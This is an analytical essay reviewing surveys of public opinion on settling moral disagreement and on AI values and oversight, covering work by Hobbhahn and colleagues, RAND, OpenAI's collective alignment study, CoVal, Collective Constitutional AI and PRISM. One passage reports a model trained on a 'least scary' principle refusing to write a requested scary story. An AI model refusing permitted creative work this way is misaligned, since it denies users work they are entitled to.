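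Real communities also share rivers, air and diseases, unlike the worlds behind Karnofsky's doors, which are self-contained and have all the wealth they need. Real communities therefore need common rules on pollution, epidemics and defence, and a way to enforce them. Communities that share more have less freedom to go their own way.

Some people also have values about how others live. Someone who thinks great inequality is wrong everywhere won't be satisfied with an equal community next to a very unequal one. A survey will miss her objection if its only question is "Would you live here?" The researcher also has to ask whether people would accept the other arrangement for their neighbours.

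A framework for living apart is therefore also a package, and a survey should spell out its rules when testing it. For example, it might have four rules, covering exit, children, shared resources and tolerance of other communities. If 93% of people accept each rule, and objecting to one is unrelated to objecting to another, only about 75% will accept all four.

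## Asking which procedure should decide

Separate communities can each run their own schools, but some disputes need one answer for everybody, such as whether a supreme court should recognise a right to abortion. People who want opposite answers may still agree on how to settle the matter. Someone who thinks abortion is wrong can lose a referendum on it and accept that the referendum decides the law, without changing their mind about abortion.

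Reflection procedures are ways of reaching a decision or improving values, such as voting, expert debate and long thought. Marius Hobbhahn, Eric Landgrebe and Beth Barnes asked Americans about such procedures in three surveys, published in 2022 and 2023. They were interested in advanced AI. Whoever builds a very powerful AI has to give it some values, and people who expect those values to be hostile to their own have a reason to fight for control of it. The researchers hoped people would have less to fight over if the AI followed a procedure that nearly everyone could accept.

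### Seven ways to make a good policy

For the first survey, they used Positly, as Karnofsky had, to recruit about 1,000 US workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Respondents first answered eight moral questions, on subjects from eating meat to incest, and disagreed about as much as one would expect. For example, about 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed.

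More than 80% of them thought it unlikely that they would change their minds in the next ten years. Most of those who saw nothing immoral in early abortion said they would keep that view even if there were strong scientific evidence that the fetus was conscious. The researchers add that they may have picked the wrong fact, since people's views on abortion could rest on something else.

Respondents then said how far they agreed with seven statements about what makes a good social policy:

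| Short name | A good social policy is one that... | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | a representative body of the people creates | Mild to strong agreement |
| Happiness | maximises happiness | Mild to strong agreement |
| Consent | most people consent to | Mild to strong agreement |
| Long thought | comes from thinking about the issue for a really long time | Mild to strong agreement |
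| Debate | comes out of a debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree | Mild to strong agreement |
| Experts | a team of world-class experts creates | Positive, but closer to neutral |
| Friends and family | my friends and family agree with | Positive, but closer to neutral |

They did this for four scenarios:

1. The researchers give no further details.
2. The procedure operates in a "good future society". Everyone there is much smarter than the smartest people today, is better educated than today's professors, has all their physical needs met, considers all perspectives and wants to find the best solution.
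3. The procedure operates in the same society, but leads to the opposite of what the respondent believes.
4. The same thing happens on the specific question of abortion.

Agreement rose from the first scenario to the second, fell in the third and fell further in the fourth. Even in the fourth, the average answer was on the agreeing side of the scale for six of the seven options. The exception was friends and family.

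Long thought did hardly any better when the setting changed to the good future society. The researchers suggest that people expect long thought to improve values whoever does it, whereas the quality of a vote or a debate depends on who takes part. When respondents had to name a favourite, they chose democracy most often and friends and family least often, and the other five procedures were about equally popular.

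Net agreement is a weak criterion for consensus, however, because it can be positive even when most people on one side of the abortion debate disagree. Suppose 70% of respondents think abortion is acceptable and 30% think it is wrong. If 75% of the first group would accept a democratic decision that went against them, but only 25% of the second group would, then 60% of the whole sample would accept defeat, even though most opponents of abortion would not. To claim broad support for the procedure, a researcher would have to show that each side would accept losing.

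The question is also a little different from the one that matters. Respondents said whether good policies come from a procedure, but a person can think that democracy usually makes good policies and still refuse to accept a particular law. She can also obey a law she thinks is bad because it won the vote. "Maximises happiness" is a goal rather than a procedure, so somebody still has to decide which abortion law would achieve it.

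The good future society makes the answers still harder to interpret. Suppose a woman who opposes abortion reads that people far wiser than anyone alive have considered every perspective and concluded that abortion is fine. She may reasonably infer that she was wrong. If so, she agrees with the policy because the story changed her mind, and her answer is weak evidence of whether she would defer to a decision she still thought was mistaken. Like Karnofsky's winning utopia, the description includes both an arrangement and an assurance that it will turn out well.

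### Opposed deciders and benevolent AIs

In the second survey, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe tested whether this agreement would hold under other wordings and less favorable questions. They randomly assigned respondents to one of three answer formats, and then to harder versions of the question. At the end, they described a society in which benevolent AIs make all the decisions.

| What changed | Effect on agreement |
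|---|---|
| The order of "agree" and "disagree" | Little or none |
| The scale, from agreement to the quality of the result | Little or none |
| A reminder to answer truthfully | Little or none |
| The result goes against the respondent's view on abortion (two versions) | Lower |
| The deciders have different political views | Lower |
| The deciders have different moral views | Lower |
| A reminder that people have flaws | Lower |
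| Benevolent AIs decide instead of benevolent humans | Much lower |

The answer formats produced similar answers. Because a scale of quality contains no statement to agree with, this suggests that the first survey's findings weren't just a product of acquiescence, though a small effect could have gone undetected.

The answers to the harder questions weaken the case for procedures as neutral ground. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe conclude that people judge a procedure partly by its results and partly by who is running it. If conservatives and liberals each accept an expert debate only when the experts share their morals, they haven't accepted the same debate. Agreement fell but didn't disappear, so the problem may not be that serious. But the harder questions are more realistic than the original one, because a procedure for settling moral conflict will nearly always involve some deciders with opposed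 views.

The AI result is hard to interpret. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe say that the only difference from the earlier scenario is whether humans or AIs decide, but they compared answers from two separate surveys, and the scenario descriptions differ in other ways. In the human version everyone's physical needs are met, which the AI version leaves out. More importantly, everybody in the human society is wise, so respondents can imagine themselves or their descendants taking part in the decisions, whereas only AIs make decisions in the AI society.

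Respondents may therefore have objected to losing their vote more than to the machines. A researcher could separate these objections by adding a third society, in which a small class of benevolent humans makes all the decisions, and assigning the three descriptions to respondents at random. If respondents disliked that society as much as the one with AIs, their objection would be mainly to rule by a few.

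### Five ways to instruct an AI

Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes asked about AI more directly in the third survey. They described three systems, each smarter than any human, neither good nor evil, and very good at carrying out the intent of its instructions. One was a personal assistant, which a user might ask about her career or the morality of an abortion. Another advised a government on policies such as taxation. The third was a robot employee that could start a company or build a suspension bridge.

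In each of the first four trial runs, respondents' examples of what the AI could do showed that they had misunderstood it, so the researchers kept rewriting the descriptions. They gave the fifth version to 1,000 Americans before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when few respondents can have used anything like the systems described. The same questions might well get different answers today.

Respondents judged five ways of setting the AI's instructions:

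- The company that made the AI decides.
- The AI asks a wide range of people what they prefer.
- The values of the people using the AI decide.
- The AI does what it believes its users would do if they had a very long time to think.
- The AI thinks about many possible outcomes and takes the action that it believes will be best for society.

Some questions were about how the AI should work, and others were about how far respondents would trust an AI that worked that way. Company control did very poorly throughout, especially on trust. User control did well for the assistant and the robot but poorly for the government adviser. This makes sense, because a person who lets an assistant follow her own values takes most of the risk herself, while an adviser that follows a minister's values affects everyone. The options involving reflection generally did better than the others, and the option based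 on the best outcome for society did well in all three roles.

The options weren't well matched, though. The last one contains an attractive goal, and the first describes a company doing whatever it likes. Few people are against the best outcome for society, just as few people in Karnofsky's survey were against ending hunger. A fairer test would give every option the same goal:

| Who works out what is best for society | Possible wording |
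|---|---|
| The company | The AI does what the company believes will be best for society. |
| The users | The AI does what its users believe will be best for society. |
| The AI | The AI does what it believes will be best for society. |

If the third option still did best, respondents would clearly trust the AI's judgement. They might instead prefer the users' judgement, or rate all three about the same. The popular option also does not settle the disputed part, since two people who disagree about abortion can each expect the AI to take their side.

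The most popular instruction gives the AI a lot of discretion, which is also odd because respondents in the second survey disliked decisions by benevolent AIs. *Aligned with who*, an online post about the surveys, notes this and suggests that the difference may come from noise or from the second survey's description of a world where AIs make all the decisions. Another explanation is that the surveys offered different options. In the third survey, people who disliked company control had to compare it with other instructions for an AI, and none of the five was "humans decide".

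### From popular procedures to an AI's values

Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes infer that developers should align AI systems to procedures for resolving moral conflict rather than to particular moral beliefs. They think this would win wider public support, make rival groups more willing to cooperate, and avoid locking in today's values, some of which may be badly mistaken. *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, their workshop paper on the first two surveys, states the conclusion more cautiously, as evidence that people "may support" this approach.

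An AI with a fixed view on abortion would displease a large share of the population, and most of those people don't expect to change their minds. That part of the argument is sound, but the claim that people already agree on procedures is weaker.

Acquiescence probably accounts for some of the agreement. The researchers raised this problem, and the second survey's quality scale partly addresses it. Acquiescence can't explain why agreement fell when the deciders held opposed views, because people who habitually agree would have agreed with those versions too. Acquiescence matters most for the finding that support stayed positive after an unwelcome decision on abortion, since that finding depends on the level of agreement and not on a comparison.

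The researchers acknowledge that their sample was neither nationally representative nor international. This is a serious limitation for their hopes about cooperation between countries. An American who accepts democracy as a way of making policy may be thinking of American voters. The researchers did not ask about a world vote, in which Americans would be a small minority, and she might feel differently about that.

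Another worry is that people may like procedures because they expect to win. Most respondents in the first survey thought the procedures' results would be a bit closer to their own view. On a question with only two answers, opposing sides can't both be right about this. To explain the appeal of procedures, the researchers give what they call a silly example, in which religious people of different denominations happily let God decide what an AI should do because each expects God to be on their side. The example also illustrates this worry, because such agreement could end as soon as God answered.

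The researchers reply that expectations can't explain everything, since the correlations between liking a procedure and expecting a favourable result were all below 0.5. In a simple linear model, the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with the other is the square of the correlation, so here

$$r^2 < 0.5^2 = 0.25$$

Expectations would therefore account for less than a quarter of the differences between respondents. This figure may be too low, because single survey questions measure opinions roughly, and rough measurement weakens correlations. A more basic problem with the reply is that a correlation reflects differences between people, so it can't show what raises everyone's answers together. If every respondent expected a debate to favour her by the same amount, the correlation would be zero, even if nobody would have supported the debate without that expectation.

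The researchers' better reply is that average agreement stayed positive for most procedures even in scenarios where the procedure decided against the respondent. These scenarios were meant to rule out agreement based on an expectation of winning, but how well they did so depends on whether respondents really imagined losing.

Losing in a survey also has no consequences, and the researchers accept that people might act differently in real life. An experiment could add modest stakes by giving each respondent $10 meant for one of two charities, one on each side of the abortion debate. She would first agree to let a vote or an expert debate decide which charity gets the money. After hearing the result, she could pay $2 to withdraw her share. If most losers on both sides left their money in, that would be much stronger evidence than agreement in a hypothetical case.

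Finally, people may approve of different procedures. Democracy was the most popular favourite in the first survey, but respondents liked several other procedures too. Suppose 80% accept a democratic decision and 75% accept the result of an expert debate, so at least 55% accept both. If the voters then ban something that the experts would allow, those people have approved two incompatible results and need another procedure to choose between them. People who agree on democracy in general could also disagree about who votes, on which questions, and whether a majority can overrule a minority's rights.

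Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes list the choice between procedures as an open problem and say they made no attempt to find the best ones. They also suggest looking for cases in which the popular instructions from the third survey would lose support. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe think people's distrust of AI deciders strengthens the case for AI systems that derive values the way humans do, and for teaching the public how advanced AIs make decisions. Teaching might reduce the distrust, but people could also learn things that increase it.

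The surveys give developers some reason to prefer procedures to fixed moral beliefs, and a stronger reason not to expect public approval for whatever a company chooses. They don't identify a procedure with broad support, and the second survey counts against the idea that people would accept any popular procedure once an AI was running it. (Whether acceptance would make a procedure legitimate is a separate question.)

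### Who should run the most capable AI?

A more recent study with a much better sample, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), asked 2,000 American adults which institutions they would trust with advanced AI. The respondents came from the American Life Panel, a standing panel run by the research organisation RAND. They were interviewed in March and April 2025, and their answers were weighted to match the adult population on age, sex, race, education and household income.

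Respondents first rated how important it is that somebody monitors and oversees AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. On a scale up to 10, 78% gave this at least a 6, and 48% gave it a 10. The question described the overseer as "a responsible entity", which makes it easy to give a high rating, and it mentioned no drawbacks.

They then chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The options appeared in random order:

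- the US government
- a foreign government
- private firms
- a public-private partnership
- a multinational partnership
- no oversight necessary
- none of the above

The most common single answer was "none of the above", so no institution had a majority. Among the substantive options, the two kinds of partnership together received more than half of the choices, while private firms and the US government had moderate support. Sargent and colleagues conclude that Americans are broadly open to collaborative oversight.

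That conclusion depends on adding support for a public-private partnership, which could be entirely American, to support for a multinational one, which would give other countries a say. A researcher could equally well have added support for the public-private partnership to support for the US government and private firms, and reported the total as support for keeping control in the United States. Since each person chose only one option, we don't know how many supporters of one partnership would accept the other.

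Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion or preferring not to answer. Some respondents probably meant that, since the list had no separate "don't know" option. But the question was about trust, so the answer could also mean that a respondent trusted none of the institutions listed. The difference matters because people without an opinion might come to accept a partnership once they knew more, while people who distrust every institution on the list might oppose any partnership.

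Another difficulty is that the question asks who should manage and operate a system, which is different from asking who should oversee it. Someone could trust a partnership of firms and government to run an AI and still want an independent regulator to inspect it. Sargent and colleagues chose their wording because they thought the public would find it easier than an abstract question about governance, and because many proposals would limit who may operate the most capable systems. Even so, the answers may not show who people think should govern AI.

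They also used a statistical model to estimate how respondents' views and circumstances affect the odds of choosing each institution instead of "none of the above". An effect of $b$ in the model multiplies these odds by $e^b$:

| Difference between respondents | Institution chosen | $b$ | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more point on the importance of monitoring | Multinational partnership | 0.208 | 1.23 |
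| One more point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI | US government | 0.135 | 1.14 |
| Household income of $100,000 or more, compared with under $25,000 | Public-private partnership | 1.075 | 2.93 |
| Male, compared with female | Public-private partnership | 0.942 | 2.57 |

Each row holds the other factors in the model constant. People who cared more about monitoring were more likely to choose a multinational partnership, while those who worried more about China leaned towards the US government and private firms. The differences by income and sex are a reason not to call either partnership a consensus choice. Women and poorer people might distrust these partnerships, or they might only have been less willing to pick an institution.

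Support for multinational partnerships is surprising because most of the same respondents wanted their own country to be ahead. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% rated the importance of US leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10, and only about 15% rated it below the midpoint of 5. These views are compatible if people want American firms to build the best systems and several countries to supervise them. They may conflict if supervision lets other countries stop an American system, a possibility the survey didn't cover.

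The list of institutions also affects which one comes first. A poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked who should determine the development of expert-level and superhuman AI. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations took the top three places, and technology companies came fourth. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, a report on another American poll, 71% trusted independent experts to govern AI, compared with 61% for technology companies, 51% for federal agencies and 37% for elected officials. The shares total well over 100%, so people could trust more than one institution. An earlier survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe also found scientists near the top. According to Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019), 50% of Americans trusted university researchers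 to build AI and 49% trusted the military, but there was no consensus on who should govern it.

RAND's list included no scientific body, so some of the people who answered "none of the above" may have wanted one. If so, the missing option would partly explain the lack of agreement. But respondents in the first survey on moral disagreement were closer to neutral about world-class experts than about democracy. People may trust scientists to judge whether an AI system is safe without trusting them to decide what it should value.

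Political scientists know little about preferences of this kind. Hibbing and colleagues, in *Who do the people want to govern*, argue that most research relies on four inadequate survey questions and assumes that people would rather rule themselves than leave decisions to elites. In their alternative theory, people want elites to keep making the important decisions, provided the elites first come to understand ordinary people's problems. A survey could test this for AI by describing the same panel of scientists to everyone and telling a random half of respondents that the scientists must spend a month each year listening to the public.

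## Surveys of how AI systems should behave

Whoever sets an AI system's instructions has to decide how it should answer people who disagree with one another. Researchers have asked the public about this in four main ways. If the town wanted to know how a chatbot should discuss its school plans, it could use any of them:

| Way of asking | What a resident would see |
|---|---|
| Ranking responses | Four answers to "Should parents or the council choose schools?", to put in order |
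| Voting on principles | "The AI should present all sides of a situation", with the choices agree, disagree and pass |
| Stating preferences | "In your own words, how should the AI behave?" |
| Direct rating | "How important is it that the AI is unbiased?", on a scale from 1 to 7 |

The ranking task is the most concrete because the resident sees what the chatbot would write. In the other three tasks she has to imagine it, and two residents who both want an unbiased chatbot may imagine quite different answers.

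### Ranking responses

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) tested whether the public agrees with it. The study recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English.

Without reading the Spec, each participant reviewed 5 to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, ranked four responses to each, and explained their choices. The team had chosen requests for which people might reasonably disagree about the best answer.

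The team then instructed a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, to rank the same responses by applying the Spec, and called this setup the Model Spec Ranker. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

Four responses make six pairs. If the team counted agreement over pairs, a typical participant put nearly five of the six in the same order as the Ranker, whereas two random rankings would agree on three. How impressive this is depends on how hard the choices were. Suppose one response is so bad that everybody puts it last. Three of the six pairs then match automatically, and agreement on the other three need only be 60%:

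$$\frac{3 \times 100\% + 3 \times 60\%}{6} = 80\%$$

The team wrote three of the four responses to represent different realistic opinions, which should have made such easy comparisons less common.

A bigger problem is that the judge, GPT-5 Thinking, may agree with participants because of its training, regardless of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affects how it interprets the Spec. The Spec also leaves room for interpretation. For example, different readers could rank the same responses differently under the rule that the model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum". One check would be to have the model rank the responses without the Spec. If agreement with participants fell only from 80% to, say, 78%, the 80% figure would mostly reflect the model's training.

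The 80% is also an average, so one group could agree with the Ranker far less often. The team recognises that participants disagreed with one another, but leaves those disagreements to future research.

Agreement was high on honesty about uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

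### From disagreements to new rules

The team tried two ways of turning these gaps into changes to the Spec. In the automated version, a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording, and reran the Ranker to see whether agreement had improved. In the other, a researcher read the answers and proposed changes, and a language model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed some things the automated version missed, for instance that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated version can handle far more answers, but it depends on the Ranker's interpretation, so it may find wording that raises the measured agreement without bringing the Spec closer to what people want.

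OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. Two summaries of its announcement, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), describe the same three outcomes:

| Proposal | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whichever politician or party it concerns | Adopted | It clarifies an existing rule |
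| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | Risk of individual political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It needs more research and better safeguards |

According to OwnYourAI, the old wording already allowed general persuasive political content, provided that it didn't exploit the characteristics of an individual or group. The new wording keeps that condition and spells out that the permission covers specific politicians, parties and campaigns. So in these cases participants quickly got changes that stayed close to what was already in the Spec. Erotica also fitted OpenAI's earlier intentions, but would have required more work on the product.

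There is a reasonable case for overruling participants on tailored political content. A participant who ranks a campaign leaflet aimed at young mothers may find it helpful, but she is judging a single leaflet, not a system that writes a different one for each of a million voters. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* still prohibits individualised campaign messages, even when a person checks each one before it goes out.

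However, the team could have told participants about the risk and asked again. It also didn't show them the final proposals, so nobody knows whether the people who prompted the adopted change would approve of its wording. The team lists this as a limitation, and also says that participants judged erotica without having to think about children's safety.

### Rating the reasons for a ranking

A ranking shows which response people prefer but not why. So after each ranking, the same participants rated six criteria for a good response, from −10 (the chatbot should avoid this) to +10 (the chatbot should do this), and could add their own. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the results as a dataset covering 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria.

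One request was "would universal basic income help the us economy?" On average, people wanted the chatbot to give evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides. They didn't want it to take a clear position or hint that poorer people are lazy.

The dataset comes in two versions. The full version keeps all the usable criteria, including contradictory ones. The core version keeps up to four highly rated criteria for each request, which are meant to be compatible. Language models did much of the sorting and merging, and people reviewed the results.

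To see how well a response meets the full set of criteria, Hitzig and colleagues calculate

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j s_j\,\bar r_j\,n_j^{1/4}}{\text{highest achievable total}}$$

Here $s_j$ is 1 if the response satisfies criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, $\bar r_j$ is the average rating of that criterion, and $n_j$ is the number of people who rated it. The fourth root gives slightly more weight to criteria that more people rated. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so a criterion that sixteen people gave an average of 5 contributes 10 points. Participants didn't see each other's suggestions, so a criterion that one person wrote was rated only by its author, and it also contributes 10 points if the author rated it 10. The score is therefore a poor measure of consensus. The most divisive criteria also drop out of the score, because strong ratings for and against cancel out.

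The core version has a different problem. Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among their participants, and this seems to have happened with a request from a parent who wanted help talking to a child "about our beliefs on being gay". Under the core criteria, the response should avoid personal opinions but also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A parent with traditional religious beliefs would call that affirmation an opinion.

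To test the scores, they asked 982 people, including 297 who hadn't taken part before, to rank new responses to 140 of the requests. People preferred the response with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking more often, putting about 75% of pairs in the same order.

Predicting a crowd's preference is easier than predicting an individual's because averaging removes disagreement. If 60% of people prefer response A to response B, a method that always picks the majority's favourite is right about the crowd but wrong about 40% of individuals. A developer who checked only whether the method matched the crowd could easily overestimate how many people would be satisfied.

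### Voting on principles

The best-known attempt to let the public write an AI's principles is the Collective Constitutional AI study, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Constitutional AI is a training method in which a model compares responses using a written list of principles, called its constitution, and learns to produce responses that fit the principles better.

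Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because a trial without this condition had produced too many junk answers. Participants voted on short statements in Polis, the tool that scores each statement by its support in every opinion group. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements.

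Participants proposed 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. The average participant voted on only 34 of these, or about one in eight. The researchers considered "The AI should report illegal activity" irrelevant because their chatbot had no way of doing so. The final list therefore can't show whether people would have wanted this.

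Agreement was high. The median Polis score was 0.70, and since there were two opinion groups, this is equivalent to about 84% agreement in each. Huang and colleagues also calculated a polarisation index,

$$PI = 1 - |a - d|$$

where $a$ is the share of voters who agree and $d$ the share who disagree. It is 1 if opinion is evenly split and 0 if it is unanimous. The median was 0.25, which is what a statement gets if 85% agree and 10% disagree.

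The statements that passed became a constitution of 75 principles. About half of its ideas also appeared in the constitution Anthropic had written for Claude. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, presenting all sides and being accessible to people with disabilities. It was also more likely than Anthropic's to describe behaviour to aim for rather than behaviour to avoid.

Some principles are so general that few people would probably vote against them, such as choosing the response that "has the most good qualities", the most worthwhile response, or the most acceptable one. Most of the more divisive statements did not make the list. The two groups disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good before individual rights, and about whether it should put individual liberty before collective welfare, so neither statement was included. Some others had too little support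 overall, including statements that an AI should have emotions, that it shouldn't give advice, and that developers shouldn't train it on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion.

The starting statements show the same pattern. The researchers wrote 21 statements as examples for participants and marked eight as potentially controversial. The eight covered subjects including free speech, historical injustice, marginalised communities and support for democracy. Only the one against endorsing conspiracy theories has a clear counterpart in the finished constitution. Participants agreed on a great deal, but the method kept only what they agreed on and gave the model no guidance on the rest.

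A principle that looks harmless can have consequences that voters didn't foresee. One of the 75 principles in the public constitution is to choose the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked the model trained on that constitution for a very scary story about death, it refused, whereas a model trained on Anthropic's list wrote one. People who voted for the principle may have been thinking of threats to humanity, and might be annoyed that the model won't write scary stories.

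The researchers trained the two models in the same way apart from the constitution, so they could compare the effects of the two constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who chatted with both found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public model showed less social bias in all nine areas tested, such as age, disability and religion. It was also two or three percentage points less representative of Americans' political opinions, for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the public model more often declining to give political opinions. If they are right, this difference came from the model following the public's wishes.

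The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution, so it isn't clear how much power the voters had. In 2026, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found no other step towards a more participatory Constitutional AI, and pointed out that this one included only Americans. OpenAI's study covered more countries but used responses instead of principles. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in such work.

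### Preferences in people's own words

PRISM, a dataset about people's experiences with language models, includes answers in participants' own words, whereas Polis voters mostly choose among sentences written by other people. Its 1,500 participants were English-speaking online workers from 75 countries, including samples that matched the British and American populations. The survey asked them to imagine giving an AI a set of core principles and to describe, in two to five sentences, how it should and shouldn't behave. The average answer was 40 words long.

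Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted these answers using a list of values based on Schwartz's theory. For each value, they recorded whether a person wanted it, rejected it, had mixed feelings or didn't mention it. Some of the results were:

| What people wrote about | For | Mixed | Against | Controversy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being truthful | 729 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
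| Being polite | 331 | 4 | 4 | 0.01 |
| Seeming human | 131 | 22 | 76 | 0.33 |
| Having guardrails, such as refusing some requests | 106 | 18 | 38 | 0.23 |
| Trying to influence users, or being biased | 12 | 5 | 265 | 0.04 |

The controversy score is the smaller of the numbers for and against, divided by all mentions. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when people are evenly split.

These counts are approximate because sorting people's sentences takes judgement. A second person independently sorted a tenth of the answers, and the two sets agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.49. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is a perfect match.

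Participants asked for truthfulness most often (49%), and no other value reached 25%. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that different people want different things. That is probably true, but these percentages are weak evidence for it. Someone who has three sentences to describe a perfect chatbot may not mention politeness because she takes it for granted. Of the 339 people who mentioned politeness, four were against it. Seeming human is a much better example of disagreement, since a third of those who mentioned it rejected it. Some wanted to feel that they were talking to a real person, while others found the idea creepy or worried that AI might replace human relationships.

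Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's more interesting claim is that people who ask for truthfulness mean different things by it. Most participants used only a word or two, such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who explained themselves fell into several camps:

- Some wanted the AI to present all sides and let users make up their own minds.
- Some wanted it to rely on experts, reputable sources or peer-reviewed science.
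- Some wanted it to give them unpopular or politically incorrect facts.

Many also wanted the AI to admit when it wasn't sure, which fits with any of these.

An AI can often satisfy more than one camp, for instance by summarising both sides of a debate and citing good sources for each. The camps conflict when experts agree and part of the public doesn't. If a user asks whether the moon landings were faked, a chatbot that defers to experts will say no, but one that gives all views equal weight may not. Consistent with this, OpenAI's participants mostly agreed with the Spec on objectivity, with some disagreement over criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

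We don't know how common each meaning is, because Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale quote people from each camp but don't count how many belong to it. Nearly everybody who wrote "accurate" may have had the same ordinary meaning in mind. Researchers could test this by showing these people several answers to the same disputed question and seeing whether they choose different ones.

People also attached conditions to their wishes. One wrote that the AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked", and many who doubted guardrails wanted to be able to override them after a warning. Letting users choose could resolve some disputes, as separate communities might, because one person's chatbot can be warm while another's stays distant. It wouldn't help with guardrails that protect third parties, since someone who wants to harm a neighbour would switch them off.

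Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale use their findings to criticise the usual way of training models on human preferences, in which people pick the better of two responses and the developer combines their choices into a single measure. They seem right that a choice between two responses can't show why a person made it, or whether she would choose differently in another situation. They also argue that AI systems still make things up because this method fails to identify what people want. This is less convincing, because developers may know that users want accurate answers without knowing how to make a model that always gives them.

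### Direct questions in Germany and the United States

In March 2024, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans from online panels for *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). The samples had quotas for sex and age in both countries, for political affiliation in the United States, and for region in Germany. Respondents rated how important each of four goals was to them "when choosing AI-enabled services", from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

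The goals were to give accurate and reliable results, prevent illegal or dangerous content, reduce bias between groups of people, and present an "aspirational view of society" that encourages positive values. A chatbot with the last goal might, for example, describe more female engineers than there really are.

Because the results are averages, the arithmetic used for Karnofsky's utopias gives the smallest share of people who can have rated each goal 5 or higher:

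| Goal | US average | US share at 5 or higher | German average | German share at 5 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.02 | at least 67% | 5.14 | at least 38% |
| Safety | 5.65 | at least 55% | 5.29 | at least 43% |
| Reducing bias | 5.54 | at least 51% | 4.75 | at least 25% |
| Aspirational view | 4.55 | at least 18% | 4.43 | at least 14% |

The true shares are probably much higher, but the averages alone guarantee that a majority of American respondents considered the first three goals important.

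Jungherr and Rauchfleisch conclude that accuracy and safety have the strongest support, and that people are more cautious about goals that involve moral judgements, such as fairness. This describes Germany well. In the United States, however, reducing bias scored almost as high as safety, and support dropped sharply only for the aspirational view, in which AI portrays society as better than it is. So Americans didn't seem to object to value judgements in general.

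The wording may explain part of the difference. The accuracy item describes a service that "consistently provides accurate and reliable information", which is a good result with no drawbacks, like "no one goes hungry". The aspirational item describes something the AI tries to do and implies that it might distort the facts. Respondents also didn't have to choose between the two. They could give both items a 7, even though an AI that shows the world as it should be can't always show it as it is.

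The scale also makes consensus harder to judge, because a 1 means that a goal isn't important and respondents can't say that it is harmful. A German who doesn't care about bias and one who thinks that efforts to correct it are political manipulation would both choose a low number. In PRISM, where people could say what they didn't want, some described guardrails as censorship.

Groups within each country differed less than one might expect. In both countries women rated safety higher than men did, by about half a point on average after allowing for other differences. Supporters of the Democrats and of the German Greens rated all four goals higher than other people did. More surprisingly, people who strongly supported free speech also rated safety slightly higher. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not think of a chatbot's output as speech. Some respondents may also give high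 ratings to anything that sounds good. This habit can't explain the whole difference between the countries, though, because Americans rated the first three goals clearly higher than Germans did and the fourth about the same.

### How abstraction affects agreement

The headline figures from these studies measure different things. The 80% in OpenAI's study is agreement with a language model's ranking. The 84% in Huang and colleagues' study is the share of each group that agrees with a typical statement, and the 49% in PRISM is the share of people who thought of truthfulness without a prompt. When Jungherr and Rauchfleisch put accuracy on a list, at least two thirds of Americans rated it 5 or higher. That share is probably higher than PRISM's because it is easier to rate a value on a list than to think of it, not because the respondents cared much more about accuracy.

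Comparisons on the same subject are more informative, and several suggest that people agree less as questions become more concrete. People want objectivity, but they differ over what a chatbot should say about a conspiracy theory. In PRISM, hardly anyone wanted an AI that tries to influence its users, yet many of OpenAI's participants favoured political content tailored to particular people. These views are compatible if people object to an AI that persuades them but don't mind one that helps them persuade others. A principle such as "AI should not influence people's opinions" doesn't distinguish between these two uses.

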